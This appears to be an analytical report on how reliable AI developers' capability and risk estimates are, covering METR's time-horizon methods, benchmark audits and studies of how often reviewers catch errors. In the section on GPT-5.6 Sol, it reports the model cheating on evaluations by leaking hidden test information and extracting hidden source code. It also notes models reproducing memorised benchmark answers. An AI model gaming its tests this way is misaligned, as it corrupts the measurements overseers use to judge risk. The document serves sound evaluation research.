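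To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

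This is fairly good evidence against widespread misuse, but it is weaker for misuse by red-teamers. Anthropic recognised that an attacker could have been hired as a red-teamer, and in that role, questions about biological weapons would have looked like ordinary work. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If one of the 378 had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had a 92% chance of missing it. Reading the other 348 would have been a small job compared with the size of this gap in the evidence, though Anthropic would still have had to rely on Sonnet 5 to flag the right transcripts.

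Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reason relies on its February assumption that attackers need long-term help. Anthropic admitted in February that it was not confident in that assumption, and said the classifiers should also block brief dangerous requests, but the contractor platforms lacked that second layer of protection.

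Anthropic also concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review, had not requested one of the August report. Anthropic had Mythos 5, another of its models, review a draft with access to internal messages, documents and code. Mythos 5 had far more access than METR had for its review of the February report, though it was reviewing its own developer. In 24 minutes it produced several criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported and that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report, adding that some would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

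## Repeating the measurement: benchmark scores and time horizons that changed on re-examination

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research despite the weak survey, partly because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself. New measurements can reveal problems that reading a report would not. Their results also depend on which tasks evaluators include, how they score them and which curve they fit, and a few of these choices have changed published figures substantially.

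### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's test suite contains about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest would take a person a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A model attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. Using the logarithm makes every doubling of length a step of the same size.

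The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × d))

Here d is the number of doublings it takes to get from the task's length to the 50% horizon. It is zero for a task at the horizon and negative for longer tasks. The fitting procedure finds the horizon and slope that make the observed passes and failures most likely. For an 80% chance of success, slope × d must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

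Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and its curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 240 minutes halved 2.3 times, or about 48 minutes. With a slope of 0.5, it is about 35 minutes. The two curves predict these success rates:

| Task length | Slope of 0.6 | Slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 35% | 38% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
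| 2 hours | 65% | 62% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 73% |
| 30 minutes | 86% | 82% |

The predictions in the table differ by at most about four percentage points, yet one 80% horizon is more than a quarter shorter than the other. Both calculations are correct, so repeating them would not show which slope is right. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6.

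### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the slope. When fitting each curve to the results, its code also applied a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. Statisticians often add such penalties, a technique called regularization, to stop a fit from following random noise, but this one made every curve slightly too flat.

The penalty's effect depended on the model's ability, according to a note by Alexander Barry (METR, 2026). A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the longest tasks in the data, and flattening the curve moves that crossing to even longer tasks. For weak models, the penalty tended to shorten the 50% horizon. The fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, so the mistake had made progress look somewhat faster than it was. It had also made 80% horizons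 too short for models in general.

METR doesn't say in the note or its update log who noticed the mistake. An outsider could have found it, because METR publishes its analysis code and data. Rerunning the code would have produced the same values, since the mistake was in the equation and not the arithmetic, but someone who fitted an ordinary logistic curve to the data with their own program would have got values that differed from METR's.

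The mistake probably did not affect METR's verdict on Opus 4.6. METR sent Anthropic its draft review of the sabotage report six days before the correction, but the corrected time horizon was shorter, which makes a finding of low risk easier to defend.

### Other choices that move the result

Even a 20% cut is small compared with the uncertainty METR had already reported. It had estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a METR post on the limitations of time horizons, one researcher admitted having "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours (METR, 2026).

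Barry also recalculated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 under several alternatives:

| Choice | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjust for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for noise | 5 h 20 min |

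In the second row, removing the model's failures on very short tasks shortens its 50% horizon, even though its record improves. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so a few failures flatten the whole fitted curve and push the 50% point outward. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply, and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

Leaving out the public tasks is a check on whether a model has seen them in training. Almost all of the drop came from removing a handful of research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised that handful. METR suspects that the drop merely shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

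The noise adjustment is meant to account for errors in the task lengths. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks and records how long they take. When it released the enlarged suite in January 2026, it disclosed that it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Barry found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. He added further random errors to the task lengths, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon with no errors. METR regards the result as very uncertain.

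None of these alternatives is obviously right, although Barry found that giving every model the same slope predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's standard method, which fits a separate slope for each. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. When it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the measured horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, even though the models had not changed.

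### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mostly on how it scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffolding.

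METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not published |

METR's standard rule is to count attempts in which the model cheated as failures. This can underestimate a model that could have done the work honestly. It can also overestimate a model, because any cheating that METR fails to detect counts as a success. Discarding the attempts instead left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval for the time horizon extended to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

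GPT-5.6 Sol's rank against other models also depends on the scoring rule. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both, though METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how much the model cheats.

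METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The re-estimation therefore did not give the reviewer evidence independent of the developer, which is its main use. It did uncover the cheating, which a reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would have had no reason to suspect.

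### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

A developer's score can also be wrong because the benchmark is faulty. SWE-bench is a widely used coding benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. A model receives a description of a problem and has to change the code to fix it, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In 2024, OpenAI released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

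That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI judged 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) to be faulty.

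In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required details of the solution that were not in the description. One required a function named exactly "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description, and many correct solutions failed as a result. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add. The remaining seven had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that OpenAI selected because a strong model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, though the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems in the same way. Selecting problems that a model struggled with is an efficient way to find tests that reject good answers, but it will mostly miss tests that accept bad ones. Such tests may be common, since METR found that the software's maintainers would not have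 accepted roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified.

The faults also help explain why progress on the test had slowed. If no model could solve the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. But a model could score higher if it had seen the answers, as some apparently had. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its chain of thought included a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the problem description did not.

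OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three reproduced the original solution or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not given too much away. Contamination like this raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, so the two errors can partly cancel out. The total score can then look plausible without being a reliable measure of how good the model is.

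### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later the same year after auditing that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final judgment. Five software engineers separately reviewed each of the same tasks.

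| Stage | Tasks judged broken | Share of the 286 flagged | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |
| Software engineers | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the test is broken is therefore a share of the whole test, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. It assumes that few of the 445 tasks that passed the filter, which OpenAI did not send to the engineers, are broken. The count for the flagged tasks is also a little unclear, because OpenAI writes that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task but doesn't explain why 37 of those tasks are missing from the engineers' total.

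The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, depending on which review is right. At least 56 of the passes, and perhaps more than 100, must have been on tasks that OpenAI now considers broken. Models could evidently still pass some broken tasks, in some cases because the hidden tests were too lax and accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents for only 4.1%.

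The analytics firm Artificial Analysis also lost confidence in SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder reports that the firm removed the test from its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026, before OpenAI published its audit.

### FrontierMath and the o3 score

FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, had errors in a larger share of its problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. A correct answer in mathematics is usually easier to define than good software, but experts still have to get it right, and few people can check problems at this level.

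When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, it reported that the model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the version released in April 2025 and got about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used better scaffolding, allowed the model more computation, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI's result may have come from an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

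The different selection of problems can't explain the whole gap if the newer set included all of the older one. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among the original 180, the score on those 180 would have been only about 16%. Most of the remaining difference probably came from the model or from the way OpenAI ran it. ARC Prize, which runs another test, also reported that the released o3 was not the model it had tested in December.

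Both scores could be arithmetically correct, but it would be a mistake to assume that a result from a preview, with a generous amount of computation, described the product that customers later received. For a safety decision, the higher score could still be more useful because it is closer to the most the technology can do. Epoch AI published its result within days of the release, too late to influence it.

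### Which figures entered a release decision

These measurements are mostly connected to actual decisions only indirectly. OpenAI writes that coding test results inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't identify any decision that the faulty tasks affected. The audits covered tests that developers had already used for months or years to describe their models.

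METR's horizons have had a clearer role, though in METR's own risk judgments. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It cited this range as part of its case that the model was a low-risk step up from GPT-5. METR made the estimate before it removed the penalty, but removing it would most likely have shortened the horizon and strengthened the case. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reached its conclusion without relying on the horizon.

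Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 is the case where a faulty test could have mattered most. The model solved about 21 of the 45 hard software problems, which came from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published its audit on 23 February 2026, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. If the 45 problems were faulty at the same rate as OpenAI's 138, only about 18 would be sound, fewer than the model solved. The rate may well be different, because Anthropic chose its problems for their difficulty and OpenAI chose those that o3 had failed. But the score was weak evidence of a limit on the model's ability until someone had checked how many of the roughly 24 failures were due to faulty problems.

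## How often second checkers find errors: experiments in medicine, software and publishing

Three experts checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it, but a later audit found 82 of the 500 faulty. Such figures are unusual because public reviews of AI estimates mostly show which errors a reviewer found, not how many the reviewer missed. To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know in advance where the errors are, so they usually plant some in a document and count how many the reviewers report.

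A search of recent preprints found no trial that measured how often second checkers find errors in a developer's compute, capability or risk estimates. The closest evidence comes from studies of journal manuscripts, spreadsheets, hospital medicines and, more recently, language models that review scientific papers.

### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

In 1998 Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' identities from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports affected the number of weaknesses they found.

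A larger trial got similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor methodological errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the major errors. Individual reviewers varied a lot. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors around the lowest average, so a reviewer one standard deviation below that average would have found fewer than one major error.

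Two of the three groups in the BMJ trial received training, one face to face and the other from a self-taught package. The training had only a small effect. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that such training may slightly improve error detection.

The error BMJ reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, meaning the study had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject. The difference isn't surprising, because a serious flaw is a reason to reject a paper, but it means that favourable reviews came disproportionately from reviewers who had missed the flaw.

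These trials are a reasonable guide to the errors METR mostly found in Anthropic's reports, where the sums were right but the method or a premise was wrong. METR probably detected more than 30% of the flaws visible in the text, since a team worked for weeks and could question the developer. The rate could be much lower for errors that aren't visible in the text, which the trials didn't test because every planted weakness was in the manuscript. For example, the report METR reviewed did not describe the reward code that could read Claude's chain of thought, so reading more carefully would not have revealed it.

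### Spreadsheets and code: what a team adds

Checking a spreadsheet is closer to checking a compute estimate, because the reviewer can see the inputs and formulas. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), by the spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko, covers nine experiments in which a total of more than 1,000 participants found 60% of the errors on average. For comparison, proofreaders catch about 81% of simple spelling mistakes and 66% of more complex ones.

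Some errors were much harder to find than others. Of 14 errors that Panko lists, three were each found by fewer than 10% of inspectors, and half were each found by fewer than 40%. Omissions, where the spreadsheet lacks a necessary component, tend to be especially hard to detect if the person who built it misunderstood the situation. They are also common. In one experiment, 31% of errors were omissions, 45% were errors of logic, and 23% were mechanical errors such as typing mistakes or pointing to the wrong cell.

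Teams find more errors than individuals. In an experiment described in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), students found 63% of the errors when working alone and 83% after meeting in groups of three. In a study of program code, individuals caught 23% of planted errors and teams of three caught 44%.

Both gains are smaller than they would be if people missed errors independently. If three people each had a 63% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 95% of errors, because all three would miss an error only 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). The same calculation for the code study gives 54%. The teams fell short of these figures by about ten percentage points in each case, most likely because some errors were hard for everyone to find.

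The groups' discussions may not have contributed much. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) had students work alone, then pooled their results for every possible group of three. These hypothetical groups would have corrected 81% of the errors, close to the 83% for groups that actually met. This suggests that a developer with two reviewers should have them work separately and then combine their lists, which Anthropic did not do in 2025.

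For a compute estimate, 60% is a plausible starting point for one person checking the formulas. A professional would probably beat the students.

### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies of the practice and concluded that there was not enough evidence to say it reduces errors. None of the studies measured whether it reduces harm.

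One of them was a simulation with planted errors. Researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give a dummy patient either insulin, which hospital policy said two nurses must check, or midazolam, a sedative that needed only one. Each task contained a wrong dose and a wrong drug:

| Planted error | Nurses who noticed, single check | Nurses who noticed, double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
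| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

Pairs of nurses did better, but two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose. The sample was small, so the difference in dose errors could be due to chance. Nurses may also be more careful with insulin whatever the policy.

The largest trial in the review covered about 129,000 doses on three hospital wards. The error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double checks, 29% lower than the rate of 2.98 with single checks. However, the researchers relied partly on staff to report their own mistakes, and error rates fell in all the wards during the trial, which suggests that staff were more careful because they knew about the trial.

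*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) helps explain why the benefit is so hard to find. Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses, of which 3,563 required a double check under hospital policy. Nurses skipped or didn't finish only 231 of these checks, so compliance looked excellent. But the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). Almost all the other checks were "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose the first nurse had worked out.

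Where policy required a double check, the study found no significant link between checking and errors. Where the check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. The optional checks may have been more thoughtful, or the nurses who chose to do them may have been more careful. The study was observational, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Nurses also tend to skip the most demanding part of a double check. In one study from Koyama's review, they followed 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but calculated the dose only 30% of the time. A record that two people checked a figure is therefore weak evidence that both worked it out. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, also distinguishes completing a check from doing it independently.

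Any reviewer who starts from a developer's draft is primed in this sense, because the draft contains the developer's conclusion, evidence and reasons. The reviewer can reduce the effect by writing down an estimate before reading the developer's. This would take an afternoon for training compute if the reviewer had the raw records. It would be much harder for a hundred-page risk report, though the reviewer could at least list the ways a model might cause harm before looking at the developer's list.

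### Programs that failed on the same inputs

People who work independently do not necessarily make independent mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities independently write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Engineers had hoped that a system could run several such versions, take a majority vote, and be far more reliable than any single version.

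Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than would have happened if the failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers who had never spoken to each other made mistakes on the same parts.

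AI evaluators have even more in common than these students, since they often use the same public tests and similar scaffolding. Several developers could run SWE-bench Verified separately and get matching scores that all include the same faulty problems. The experiment didn't measure how often this happens in AI testing, but it undermines the practice of multiplying two small failure rates to estimate how often both checks will fail.

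### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a long report in minutes, so a developer could run dozens of reviews, but early results were poor. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SPOT from 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them. Only 6% of the errors it reported matched a known one, which means about 15 false alarms for every hit. The researchers counted every unmatched report as false, so a few could have been real errors that nobody had noticed.

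o3's performance depended heavily on the type of error. Given four attempts, it found 63% of the mistakes in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, a category in which the otherwise weaker GPT-4.1 found 44%. SPOT says little about wrong assumptions. Just two of its 91 errors concern how the authors set up an experiment, and the researchers deliberately left out any error that a reader could detect only with outside data or code.

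Newer models score much higher on newer tests, though the tests differ too. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and compared twelve AI reviewers. One of these, Skepthical, was their own. These are the detection rates for three of the stronger systems on the astrophysics papers:

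| Type of error | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | Claude Code with the same instructions | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 80% | 91% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 71% | 74% |
| General issues | 73% | 56% | 82% |
| Citations | 18% | 27% | 47% |
| All | 61% | 61% | 71% |

Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run programs, did best on numbers because it wrote short scripts to check them. Skepthical did best on citations because it always retrieved the cited papers and checked what the author claimed against them, which can reveal misquotations that a reader would miss without opening the source. It lost this advantage on the machine-learning papers, probably because the literature was already in the other models' training data. False alarms were far less common than in SPOT, under 10% for most systems.

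Those results suggest that a developer could probably catch most slips in a risk report by having a model recompute every figure before publication. The citation results are a better analogy for checking a premise about training, which a model could do only with access to the training code.

Models, like people, have trouble detecting omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found his first set of errors too easily for the test to be useful, so he made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting information. GPT-5.5 then found 71, the most of any system, and the weakest system found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven that they all missed were deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that all measures had been reported, and no system flagged its absence.

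Litvak concludes that different models are surprisingly uncorrelated in the errors they find, and combining them clearly helps, but they are still far from independent. If the eleven systems in his main comparison had missed errors independently, each at its own rate, together they would have missed about one error in 6,500, but they missed seven in 100. Running the same model three times found no more errors, whereas in SPOT, four attempts roughly doubled the number that o3 found. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and someone would have to read them all.

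The closest match to a capability estimate is a test of experiment designs from AI research. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took designs from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one flaw in the method, usually by changing about 2% of the text. The flaws included unfair comparisons, leaked test data and measurements that didn't match the claim. The last of these was also the problem with Anthropic's "<50%" survey option. A model was shown 1,858 pairs and got credit for a pair only if it chose the sounder design in both orders. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, compared with 25% for guessing.

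In one respect this is much easier than a real review, since the model is told that one of two nearly identical designs is worse. But the researchers removed the pairs that a panel of models found easy. They also estimate that about 14% of the remaining pairs aren't valid questions, so even a perfect reviewer might not score 100%.

The kind of error the models made may matter more than their score. They tended to prefer a flawed design if it was more specific, followed common practice or openly disclosed the flaw. Risk reports are full of specific detail and candid disclosure, so a model reviewing one could easily credit the developer for admitting a weakness without checking whether the weakness undermines the conclusion.

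The criticisms that Mythos 5 made of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report don't show how many problems it missed. A developer could get a rough estimate by planting known errors in a draft before giving it to the model. This experiment would take little effort, and it hasn't yet been done for release estimates.

### A risk model that passed internal review

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for calculating value at risk for a large portfolio of credit derivatives, run from London. Value at risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. An internal team, the Model Review Group, approved the new model. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year.

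In 2013 the bank's own task force reported that staff had run the calculation through a series of spreadsheets, copying and pasting data between them by hand. One formula divided the difference between an old rate and a new one by their sum, when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. The sum is twice the average, so this halved the result, and the task force thought the error had probably understated volatility by a factor of two.

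The Model Review Group had noticed that the manual process was prone to error. It approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the bank would automate the process, and asked for only limited testing against past results. People at the bank also thought the old model was too cautious, so they expected a better one to give a lower figure, and the lower figure didn't prompt them to look for a mistake.

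The trades themselves caused the loss, but the spreadsheet error made the portfolio look safer while the positions were growing. Simply rerunning the calculation would have missed the error, as it would have missed METR's slope penalty. The way to find it was to rebuild the calculation from its written description.

An AI developer's evaluation code is at least as complicated as JPMorgan's spreadsheets, and a methodology review usually covers the description of a test, not the program that runs it. JPMorgan's reviewers worked for the bank and could have asked to see every cell, while METR has had far less access.

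### How many errors remain after a review

Suppose that 5% of estimates contain an arithmetic error and 10% contain an assumption error, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the arithmetic errors and 20% of the assumption errors. Out of 100 estimates, the reviewer would catch four of the five arithmetic errors and two of the ten assumption errors, leaving one arithmetic error and eight assumption errors. Someone who looked only at the corrections might think that arithmetic was the main problem.

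These rates are invented but not outlandish. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites a sample of papers from *Nature* and the BMJ in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying. The 80% catch rate is somewhat generous compared with the 60% in Panko's experiments. The 20% rate is a little below that of journal reviewers, which seems fair for documents whose most important premises may be impossible to check just by reading them.

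Adding reviewers helps only if they can find different errors. Imagine that half of the ten assumption errors are invisible to anyone who reads the report, perhaps because they are in the training code, and that each reviewer finds 40% of the other half. One reviewer still catches 20% overall. The results with more reviewers are quite different:

| Number of reviewers | Arithmetic errors left | Assumption errors left if reviewers miss them independently | Assumption errors left if half are invisible |
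|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 | Almost none | 1.1 | 5.0 |

If ten reviewers missed errors independently of one another, about one assumption error would remain in 100 estimates. If they all read the same report and couldn't inspect the work behind it, at least five would remain, however many reviewers the developer hired. After the first review, a second reader of the report would reduce the number of errors from 8 to 6.8. A second reviewer who instead inspected the training code, and caught 40% of the five errors that can't be found from the report, would reduce it to 6.

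### What a hidden flaw does to a small risk

The errors that remain matter most when a developer claims that a risk is tiny. Ord and colleagues point out that a risk report only gives the probability of harm on the condition that its argument is sound. The overall probability has a second part:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a million to the overall risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the chance that the report is wrong. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

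Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw could mean the true risk is lower than the report claims, but they argue that when the claimed risk is already close to zero, the true figure has far more room to be higher.

They give an example from physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation, after about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

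The safety case turned out to contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower still, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion was right even though experts had approved a faulty argument for it. Similarly, METR rejected parts of the argument in Anthropic's reports but accepted the verdict. A flawed premise doesn't always mean a dangerous model, so P(harm | argument flawed) could be small.

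The formula also gives a way to put a value on a review. If a reviewer looks for flaws and finds none, the chance that the argument is flawed goes down, but how far depends on how good the reviewer is. Starting from the same example:

| What has been checked | Chance that a hidden flaw remains | Total risk per million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 11 |
| A reviewer who catches 20% of flaws found none | 0.8% | 9 |
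| A reviewer who catches 80% of flaws found none | 0.2% | 3 |
| A second, fully independent argument supports the same figure | 0.01% (both flawed) | 1.1 |

A clean report from a reviewer who catches a fifth of flaws adds surprisingly little assurance. The independent argument adds much more, which is why Ord and colleagues recommend it alongside having other people repeat the calculations. But it has to be independent, because if half of the flaws in the first argument also affect the second, the total is about six in a million instead of 1.1 in a million. METR's tests of Opus 4.6 were independent of Anthropic's staff survey in this sense.

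This applies to AI only to a limited extent. Anthropic expresses its risk in words such as "very low", so there is no figure to put into the formula, and nobody has a good estimate of how often such arguments are flawed. The effect also shrinks quickly as the claimed risk grows, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, notes that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". If a developer put the risk at 1%, and the true risk would be 10% if its argument were flawed, a 1% chance of a flaw would raise the total only to 1.09%. It would then be more pressing to ask whether anyone should accept a 1% risk at all.

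## Who requires a review, and what the reviewer may see and publish

Anthropic did not have to let METR review its February 2026 Risk Report. Its policy required an outside review only if two conditions were both met, and Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the first. METR therefore worked on terms the two organisations had agreed between themselves. Such terms affect which errors a reviewer can find and whether the public learns of them.

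### When Anthropic must commission a review

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It requires Anthropic to commission at least one outside review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the redactions prevent outside readers from judging whether they agree with its conclusions.

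Combining the two conditions makes some sense, since outside researchers can examine a complete public report themselves. But the first condition depends on the estimate that most needs checking. If Anthropic underestimates a model's capabilities, it will conclude that the model isn't highly capable and won't be required to seek an outside review.

The second condition has a gap too, because a developer can leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything. METR had no redactions to comment on in the section about automated research, yet Anthropic's argument there relied heavily on in-house tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. Read literally, such a section would not be significantly redacted under the policy. Nothing suggests that Anthropic left out the evidence to avoid a review. Still, it would be safer if the condition depended on whether outsiders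 can check the argument rather than on how much is redacted.

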